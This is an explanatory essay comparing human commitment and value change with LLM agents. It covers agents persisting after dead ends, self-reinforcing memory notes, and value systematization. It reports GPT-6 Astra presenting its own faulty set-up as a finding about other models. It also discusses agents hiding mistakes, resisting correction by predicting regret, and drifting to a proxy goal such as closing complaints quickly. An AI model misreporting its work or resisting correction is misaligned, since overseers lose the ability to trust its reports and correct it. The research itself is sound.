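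*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) examines persistence with a goal instead of an investment. It includes a computer game in which players fill fishing nets with crabs, octopuses or fish. Players choose one animal for each net and then receive offers of animals, so they can end up sticking with a goal they should abandon, as people often do. Across the study's experiments, models seldom matched human choices of goal unless the researchers used special techniques to elicit such choices.

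Newer models do sometimes persist when they have a long record of unsuccessful work. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, had agents answer questions by searching small collections of invented documents, so that they couldn't rely on facts from training. Before the agents began, the researchers gave some a history of ten search steps along a dead end and others an equally long history of neutral work. They then recorded whether each agent ever switched to a productive line of search. They also compared identical work described as the agent's own or as someone else's.

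| Model | Drop in switching after dead ends, compared with neutral work (percentage points) | Drop when the work was described as the agent's own |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7 | −1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5 | 17.4 | −3.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 63.5 | −8.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.0 | −0.5 |

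Almost every model switched in all the neutral trials, so even Claude Opus 5 escaped the dead end about 85 percent of the time. Greater capability didn't make the models less susceptible, as Opus 5 was affected more than the smaller Haiku 4.5. None of the differences between "own" and "someone else's" work was statistically detectable. If the agents had been justifying their past efforts, ownership should have mattered. The results fit continuation better, where a record full of one kind of search leads to more of the same.

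*The Cost of Failure* (2026) reports a similar problem in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The study added records of failed actions to some agents' contexts and deleted them from others. Keeping the failures made later performance worse, and not just because they made the context longer. But error messages can also help, for instance by showing an agent that it has to open a cupboard first. An agent that keeps its whole history keeps this information along with the failed attempts.

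### Does it matter whose answer it was?

One experiment did find that ownership mattered. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) gave models a chance to revise their first answer and found them less willing to change it when it was visible than when it was hidden. But when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model of similar size, the reluctance disappeared. The model changed its mind 33 percent of the time with the answer visible and 31 percent with it hidden.

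Hiding the answer removed the effect, so the first choice had left no lasting commitment in the model. Simple continuation doesn't fully explain the result either, since the label made a difference. The model might have learned from human writing that people defend their own answers. It is unclear why a label mattered here but not for Xiao and Yu's agents. Perhaps it is because an answer to a question is a position a person might defend, while a list of searches only records what happened.

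Other studies use "own" more loosely. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) includes an escalation test that describes a past decision as the model's or as someone else's, then presents evidence that it was wrong. The model never made the decision, so the test measures its response to being told that it had. *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (2025) describes experiments by Zhuang and colleagues that are closer to Brehm's toaster study. Models misremembered the features of options in favour of the one they had chosen, and judged neutral features more favourably if they belonged to it.

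Current models show something similar in ordinary work. Epoch AI, a research organization, tested six of them on tasks from its own staff's jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. In research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by humans.

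*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an example from an earlier round of these tests. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them so little text that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as an important finding about those models instead of a flaw in its set-up.

A model might do this to defend a mistake, or because it never noticed the mistake. It may also prefer its own work without being loyal to it. Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart when asked for a graphic in Epoch's house style, and the same poor judgment could lead it to prefer cluttered charts. Researchers could separate these explanations by attributing the same work to different authors, and by asking a second model to judge it.

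### Giving way to other people and to evidence

Models may also change their answers too easily. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) measured what share of peers had to disagree with a model before it reversed its opinion, for example on green energy. The share was more than 70 percent for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 40 to 50 percent for GPT-4o-mini, both old models. How easily a model switched also depended on whether it was moving from yes to no or from no to yes. Bose's models kept their answers against a unanimous majority, but they were judging lines, where the right answer was obvious.

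In *Confident but Conflicted*, Lerman (2026) tested whether language models are open-minded or merely gullible. The experiment used 12 claims about health and varied the quality of the contrary evidence and the authority of its source. The four models differed considerably in how easily they yielded, but none shifted much on claims that were clearly false. Lerman calls the conflict between a model's answer and new evidence cognitive dissonance. As Festinger described it, dissonance could also arise from a person's own behaviour, which this experiment doesn't involve.

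Xiao and Yu tested agents that could look for the evidence themselves. They sometimes included a wrong suggestion from the user and compared the agents' accuracy with that of agents given no suggestion. The wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 42 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 44 for GPT-5.6 Luna, but barely changed it for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.

The agents that went wrong failed in different ways. GPT-5.6 Sol's searches became 41 points less likely to turn up any evidence against the suggestion. GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 turned up such evidence about as often as before, but their accuracy fell by about 21 points. Telling agents to look for contrary evidence didn't reliably help, since in some cases they opened more of it and became less accurate.

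Agents were also more likely to adopt a wrong answer when a document supporting it came first in the search results. The increase ranged from 8 to 66 percentage points for the nine models with clear results. When agents received all the documents in full at the outset, order made no detectable difference for nine of the ten models tested, so their errors depended partly on what they chose to read. When Claude Opus 5 saw the misleading document first, it adopted the wrong answer in 43 percent of trials in which it didn't open the correct document, and in none of the 58 in which it did. MiniMax M2.5 adopted the wrong answer 66 percent of the time even after opening the correct document.

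These agents followed a suggestion or a search result rather than defending a view of their own. A person who did the same might seem stubborn to anyone who saw only the final answer.

### How to test for a lasting change

Most of these researchers asked their final question while the essay, the choice or the dead end was still in the model's context. Two experiments removed such text, one by hiding the first answer and the other by deleting records of failure, and this reduced the effect in both. None of the researchers changed a model's weights to test whether it would become committed to an earlier choice. *The Cost of Failure* does describe further training, but that training was meant to make agents fail less often.

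A direct test would have a model write an essay in favour of Putin and then rate him under four conditions:

| When the model rates Putin | What a shift towards the essay would show |
|---|---|
| In the same conversation | The effect exists, but it could be imitation or continuation |
| In a new conversation with no notes | An error in the procedure, because nothing has carried over |
| In a new conversation with a summary the model saved | The notes carry the effect, and deleting them should remove it |
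| In a new conversation, after training on the first one | The weights have changed |

Even a shift in the last condition wouldn't show that the model was staying consistent with its own choice, because training on any pro-Putin essay might make it more favourable to him, whoever wrote the essay. The researchers would also need to train copies of the model on the same essay labelled as the user's work, and on conversations in which the model had no choice about what to write.

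## Which of the human mechanisms an AI agent would share

An AI agent can save notes in one conversation and read them in the next. Seth Herd argues in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025) that such notes could change an agent's values while it is in use. At the time, Herd knew of no agent that managed its own long-term memory. By October 2026, researchers were running agents through ten rounds of writing lessons to memory and reusing them.

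### How an agent's values might settle

Herd's argument starts with changes in belief. Suppose developers have trained an agent to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people. While working on a task, it concludes that "people" includes some animals or some AI systems, and it saves that conclusion. Its values are worded as before, but it now applies them very differently. Herd compares this to a child who becomes a vegetarian after learning that meat comes from killing animals.

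If the agent kept thinking about its values and saving the results, its values might become more coherent, a process Herd calls "value crystallization". This could continue until the agent reached reflective stability, meaning that it would keep its present goals after thinking them over. Herd thinks this could be good or bad, depending on which values end up stable. The endpoint may depend heavily on the path, or it may be predictable from a good enough description of the starting point. Herd found no detailed analysis of how an agent with several vague goals would reach reflective stability.

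Richard Ngo proposes one route in *Value systematization* (2023). An agent systematizes its values when it starts treating them as special cases of something simpler and broader, much as physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Ngo's clearest human example is the utilitarian, who starts with ordinary moral intuitions and ends up caring mainly about total welfare. Ruth might likewise decide that loyalty and honesty both matter because violating either hurts people. She could then give the police officer whichever answer does less harm. But she would no longer have a reason to stay loyal to a friend when betraying them would hurt no one.

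Ngo describes a trade-off between simplicity and conservatism, which here means keeping the values one already has. People don't always choose simplicity. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants left many of their conflicts unresolved, and Ngo says that people rarely systematize their taste in food. Ngo expects early advanced AI to be more conservative than people, because brains are more limited in size and data and so need to simplify more.

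Simpler values can also be worse. In Ngo's examples, an agent that values connecting emotionally with people and appearing trustworthy might come to treat both as ways of gaining influence. One that values obedience and human morality might reinterpret both as doing what people would have wanted in some idealized setting. Ngo thinks the process is hard to predict or detect, and acknowledges that the whole account is speculative.

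A commenter on Ngo's post asks why an agent would replace its values with a simpler one. If it cares about three things and notices that one simpler value would generate them, it can use that value as a shortcut and go on caring about the original three. Ngo replies that an agent often can't decide what to do from its original values when they conflict, and that a capable agent will try to repair thinking that doesn't make sense. Another commenter suggests the smaller repair of adding an exception for the awkward case, as chess players do when they refine their rules through experience. Ngo is right that Ruth can't work out what to say to the officer from her values, but she could add an exception and keep both values.

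### Why they might keep changing

Nora Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, argues that any realistic account of human values has to allow them to change. People replace values, add new ones and refine old ones. For example, someone who thought honesty meant not saying false things may come to think it also forbids misleading people with true ones. Ammann counts a change as real only if it could have gone another way. A child who hates violence might become a pacifist, or might decide that only a powerful state can keep the peace, so the child's values don't determine the adult's.

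Ammann's main argument is that nobody with a limited mind can start out with a view on everything, so sooner or later they meet something new and have to decide what they think of it. This would apply to AI agents as well as people. One objection is that the agent may only be finding new means to old ends. If you want a yellow box because you think it contains chocolates, and lose interest when you find it empty, your values haven't changed. Ammann's argument is more convincing when a new situation brings two old values into conflict, because the agent then has to rank or refine them.

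Ammann also draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard, who describes people trying to acquire values they don't yet have, such as courage or a love of fine cooking. These people reflect on their values in order to change them, so reflection need not lead an agent to keep its current goals.

In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that human values change in messy ways, and point out that people have come to care about enslaved strangers they once ignored. But they expect an AI that can modify itself to settle eventually on goals it endorses. The AI has reason to correct a false belief about biology, because such a belief gets in the way of almost any goal. But if its goal is to bake 300-metre-tall cheesecakes, it has no reason by its own standards to change that goal, because keeping it will lead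 to more of them.

This works best for an agent with one clear goal. An agent with several goals can criticize one by the standards of another, as Ruth can criticize her loyalty from the standpoint of honesty. Yudkowsky and Soares also think that small early thoughts could send an AI in very different directions before it settled. They know people who trace their adult philosophy to a single thought they had at five, six or seven.

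The order in which an agent thinks through hard cases could affect which values it keeps. Consider a hypothetical agent that values honesty, kindness and obedience. It judges that honesty matters more than kindness in one case, kindness more than obedience in another, and obedience more than honesty in a third. If it drops the less important value each time it settles a case, the case it considers first determines which value remains.

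| First case it considers | Dropped first | Dropped next | Value left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty against kindness | Kindness | Honesty | Obedience |
| Kindness against obedience | Obedience | Kindness | Honesty |
| Obedience against honesty | Honesty | Obedience | Kindness |

The agent ends up with coherent values every time, and could defend each result by citing the cases it had considered. The order of cases also affected which principles the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study endorsed. If the agent instead kept all three values and tried to rank them, it would never finish, because no ranking fits all three judgments. It could also stop looking for a ranking and accept that different values take priority in different cases.

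### The human mechanisms one by one

Whether an agent's values would settle, and whether they would then be hard to change, depends partly on which human mechanisms the agent shares.

| Mechanism | What it depends on in people | Does an agent have it? | Effect of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting beliefs together | Thinking about related beliefs at the same time | Yes, for whatever is in its context | Quick coherence, which is lost with the context unless the agent saves it |
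| Discomfort at inconsistency | An unpleasant feeling | Unknown | Perhaps less reason to avoid noticing a conflict, but also less to resolve it |
| Justifying oneself to others | Reputation, jobs and friendships | Only if training rewards looking right | Less defence of past choices, but perhaps more hiding of mistakes |
| Settled social roles | Work, family and friends | It has an assigned role, which someone can change at once | Stability that can end abruptly |
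| Biological ageing | Changes in the brain, which are hard to separate from changes in circumstances | No | Age alone makes it neither more nor less open |
| Losing the original reasons | Forgetting | Depends on what it saves | Better or worse than people, by design |
| Learning from one's own conclusions | Repetition and memory | Yes, through notes or training | Possibly much faster entrenchment |

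An agent can compare far more statements at once than Ruth can, so it may find contradictions that she would miss. In the network model with learning, agreement between beliefs strengthens the links between them, but this doesn't happen in an agent during ordinary use. An agent's coherence within a conversation is therefore weak evidence of lasting commitment.

Even in people, discomfort may matter less than dissonance theory suggests, since it didn't explain the effect of the essays in the replication by Vaidis and colleagues. An agent that felt nothing could still resolve contradictions if its developers had trained it to give consistent answers.

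Agents have no careers to protect, which may be one reason o4-mini moved money out of failing divisions more readily than people did. But training could give agents another reason to care how they look. Ngo says people may mistakenly reward them for appearing trustworthy even when they aren't. An agent trained this way might keep a doomed project going because cancelling it would look bad, as a human manager might.

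People's surroundings, such as a churchgoer's friends, help keep their values stable. An AI agent lacks this support because an operator can turn it from a bookkeeper into a tutor by rewriting its instructions. But a narrow role could still shape an agent's values if developers trained it further on that work. Ngo describes value concretization, in which a broad value narrows to the cases that keep coming up. For example, an agent that valued resources in general might come to value only money if that was the only resource it dealt with.

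The panel studies can't show how an agent will change with age, because a model has neither a biological youth nor an unsettled early life. Developers decide when it learns and how fast. Ngo notes that they might make training change a network more slowly, because a model whose values often shifted would be less reliable.

People can forget why they started doing something and come to value it for its own sake. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of someone who drives to the same grocery store a hundred times, moves to another city and misses the drive. An agent could avoid this by saving its reasons along with its conclusions. But many agents save summaries, and *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that repeated summarizing can distort a preference and make it seem stronger. "The user liked the shorter draft" might become "the user prefers short drafts", and later "the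 user hates detail".

An agent that loses its reasons can also easily make up new ones, as people in the choice-blindness experiments did when their answers were switched. If it saved its explanation of an old note, a later reader might mistake that explanation for the original reason.

### Differences with no human parallel

Developers can save a copy of an agent before it reflects, then run it a thousand times with the same hard cases in different orders. If the copies end up with similar values, the order matters little. If their values differ widely, any one result is partly an accident. Some runs would need to repeat the same order to show how much the model's answers vary anyway. This test is impossible with people, who can't be reset to reflect again from the beginning. Herd suggests testing simple agents with memory in text-based virtual environments, where they wouldn't need to be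 very competent.

Copying can also spread a mistake. If one conversation in 100,000 leads an agent to a strange conclusion about its goal, and a million conversations take place each day, about ten copies will reach that conclusion daily. If each copy keeps its own notes, there are only ten affected agents to find, but if the copies share a memory, one bad note can affect them all. *From Storage to Experience* (2026) describes shared memory as a way to keep a group of agents working towards the same objective, and shared memory would also keep them working towards a mistaken one. The copies might then seem to confirm one another, although they had all read the same note.

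People can read, correct or delete an agent's notes. Its weights are harder to read and edit, but a developer can retrain the model. Whether an agent with stable goals would accept retraining depends on those goals. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the latest version of OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave requires them to support oversight, correction and shutdown, and to flag their disagreements. An agent could hold these requirements as values and be both coherent and correctable.

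Ngo's account suggests that an agent that had come to interpret obedience as doing what people would ideally want might resist a correction because it predicted they would regret making it. The passages Mowshowitz quotes address this problem. A model may point out that a user might regret an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision already made. OpenAI applies the same approach to instructions from developers and from itself.

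Another difference is that developers can train an AI agent towards stated principles. Parents also teach children principles, but they can't adjust a child's brain until the child's behaviour matches a published text. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI organizes its guidance around five values: following what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to act for themselves, and taking care. OpenAI wants models to use good judgment where instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz notes that the five values often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers. Hard examples would be more useful here, because an agent has most reason to reconsider its values when they conflict.

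Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) emphasizes that the document explains the reasons behind the company's intentions. Research on people gives some grounds for expecting this to help, since supporting reasons made the values of Maio and Olson's participants more stable. But preparation also helped people resist an attack on the value of equality, and nobody tested whether a good argument would still have persuaded them. Giving a model reasons might therefore make it more thoughtful about its values, or only better at defending them.

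Stated principles are only a target. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models don't yet fully reflect the Spec and that the company is exploring new ways to teach the values. Models may also influence the principles used to train their successors. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its contributors, so a model's conclusions could reach later models without passing through any agent's notes.

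### A conclusion that becomes a premise

Suppose a company gives an agent the goal of resolving customers' complaints. The agent notices that customers who get a quick, firm answer seldom write again, so it saves a note: "My goal is to close complaints quickly." In its next session, it reads the note as a fact about its job, so it gives short answers and asks no follow-up questions. When it reviews the log and finds it full of closed complaints, it concludes that the approach is working and writes a more confident note.

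Some of those customers were satisfied and others gave up, but the log looks the same either way. The agent now has a coherent goal, a plan for achieving it and a growing record of apparent success, none of which shows that the first note was right.

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, call this kind of loop self-reinforcing error. In their example, an agent has trouble reaching an online service, records that the service has failed, and then avoids it, so it never discovers that the problem was temporary. Their remedy is to save several possible conclusions, each with its own probability. When new evidence supports a conclusion, its probability rises from p to

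1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ)

where Δ is the strength of the evidence, from 0 to 1. The probability can't go above 0.99. The system did better on average than existing memory designs in tests on long conversations and simulated household tasks.

Probabilities alone wouldn't fix the complaints agent, though. Suppose it starts 50 percent confident in its note and treats each session's closed complaints as new evidence with a strength of 0.3.

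| Sessions counted as evidence | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the note | 50% | 65% | 83% | 92% | 99% |

This evidence should have left the agent's confidence at 50 percent, because the agent would see closed complaints whether or not it had understood its goal. Keeping the alternative in mind would help only if it led the agent to act differently, such as by asking customers whether their problem had been solved.

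Deleting the note might not be enough either. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, point out that a mistaken rule influences an agent's actions, and that the agent can infer the same rule again from records of those actions. They tested four kinds of memory on simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments, using three language models. The table gives the average success rate for each kind of memory across the nine combinations of task type and model, alongside the rate for a standard agent that keeps no memory between tasks.

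| What the agent kept between tasks | Average success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Its conclusions | 49% |
| Its conclusions and the records of what it did | 49% |
| The records only | 54% |
| The records, with fresh conclusions drawn for each task and then discarded | 60% |

Agents did better with saved conclusions than with no memory, but raw records worked better still in seven of the nine combinations. The best design also learned from past results whether to draw conclusions and what kind to draw, so discarding its conclusions may not explain its whole advantage. These experiments measured success at tasks with a fixed goal, and the evidence that mistakes led to the same mistakes again is only correlational. Even so, the complaints agent could easily repeat its mistake, since its log would still be full of short answers and closed complaints.

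Several choices by the designers would affect whether the note became entrenched.

| | Makes the note harder to dislodge | Makes it easier to correct |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent saves | The conclusion alone | The conclusion, its reasons and the original instruction |
| How it treats the note | As a replacement for its goal | As a guess about how to achieve its goal |
| What it counts as evidence | Records of its own actions under the note | Results that would differ if the note were wrong |
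| Who checks the note | Only the agent | Someone who can also find later notes and records based on it |
| How far the note spreads | To other copies, or into training data | To one copy, on trial |

*From Storage to Experience* supports the first of these, as it describes explicit, lasting goals as a way to keep agents from drifting from their objectives. Memory can therefore preserve the original goal as well as a mistaken reading of it. The complaints agent would be safer if it compared its notes with its original instruction before every session. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* proposes a similar comparison between an agent's current memory and a trusted reference record.

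Agents could also test conclusions before saving them. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) treats each proposed change to long-term memory as a hypothesis. It warns that better performance on the current task is an unreliable reason to save a change, because a lesson that looks useful may be an unsafe shortcut or apply too broadly. The complaints agent's note would pass a test based on how many complaints the agent closed, but would probably fail one based on a sample of customers who had stopped writing.

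The company could use the same customers to test whether the agent had become rigid. It could show one copy of the agent a careful survey in which most of them said they had given up, and another copy a few angry messages that proved nothing. If only the survey led the agent to revise its note, the agent would still be open to good reasons, however long it had held its view. If neither changed the note, the company could delete the note and the records it had influenced, then show a fresh copy the same survey. If the fresh copy accepted the survey, the obstacle was the agent's memory; if it also refused, the cause was probably its training or instructions.
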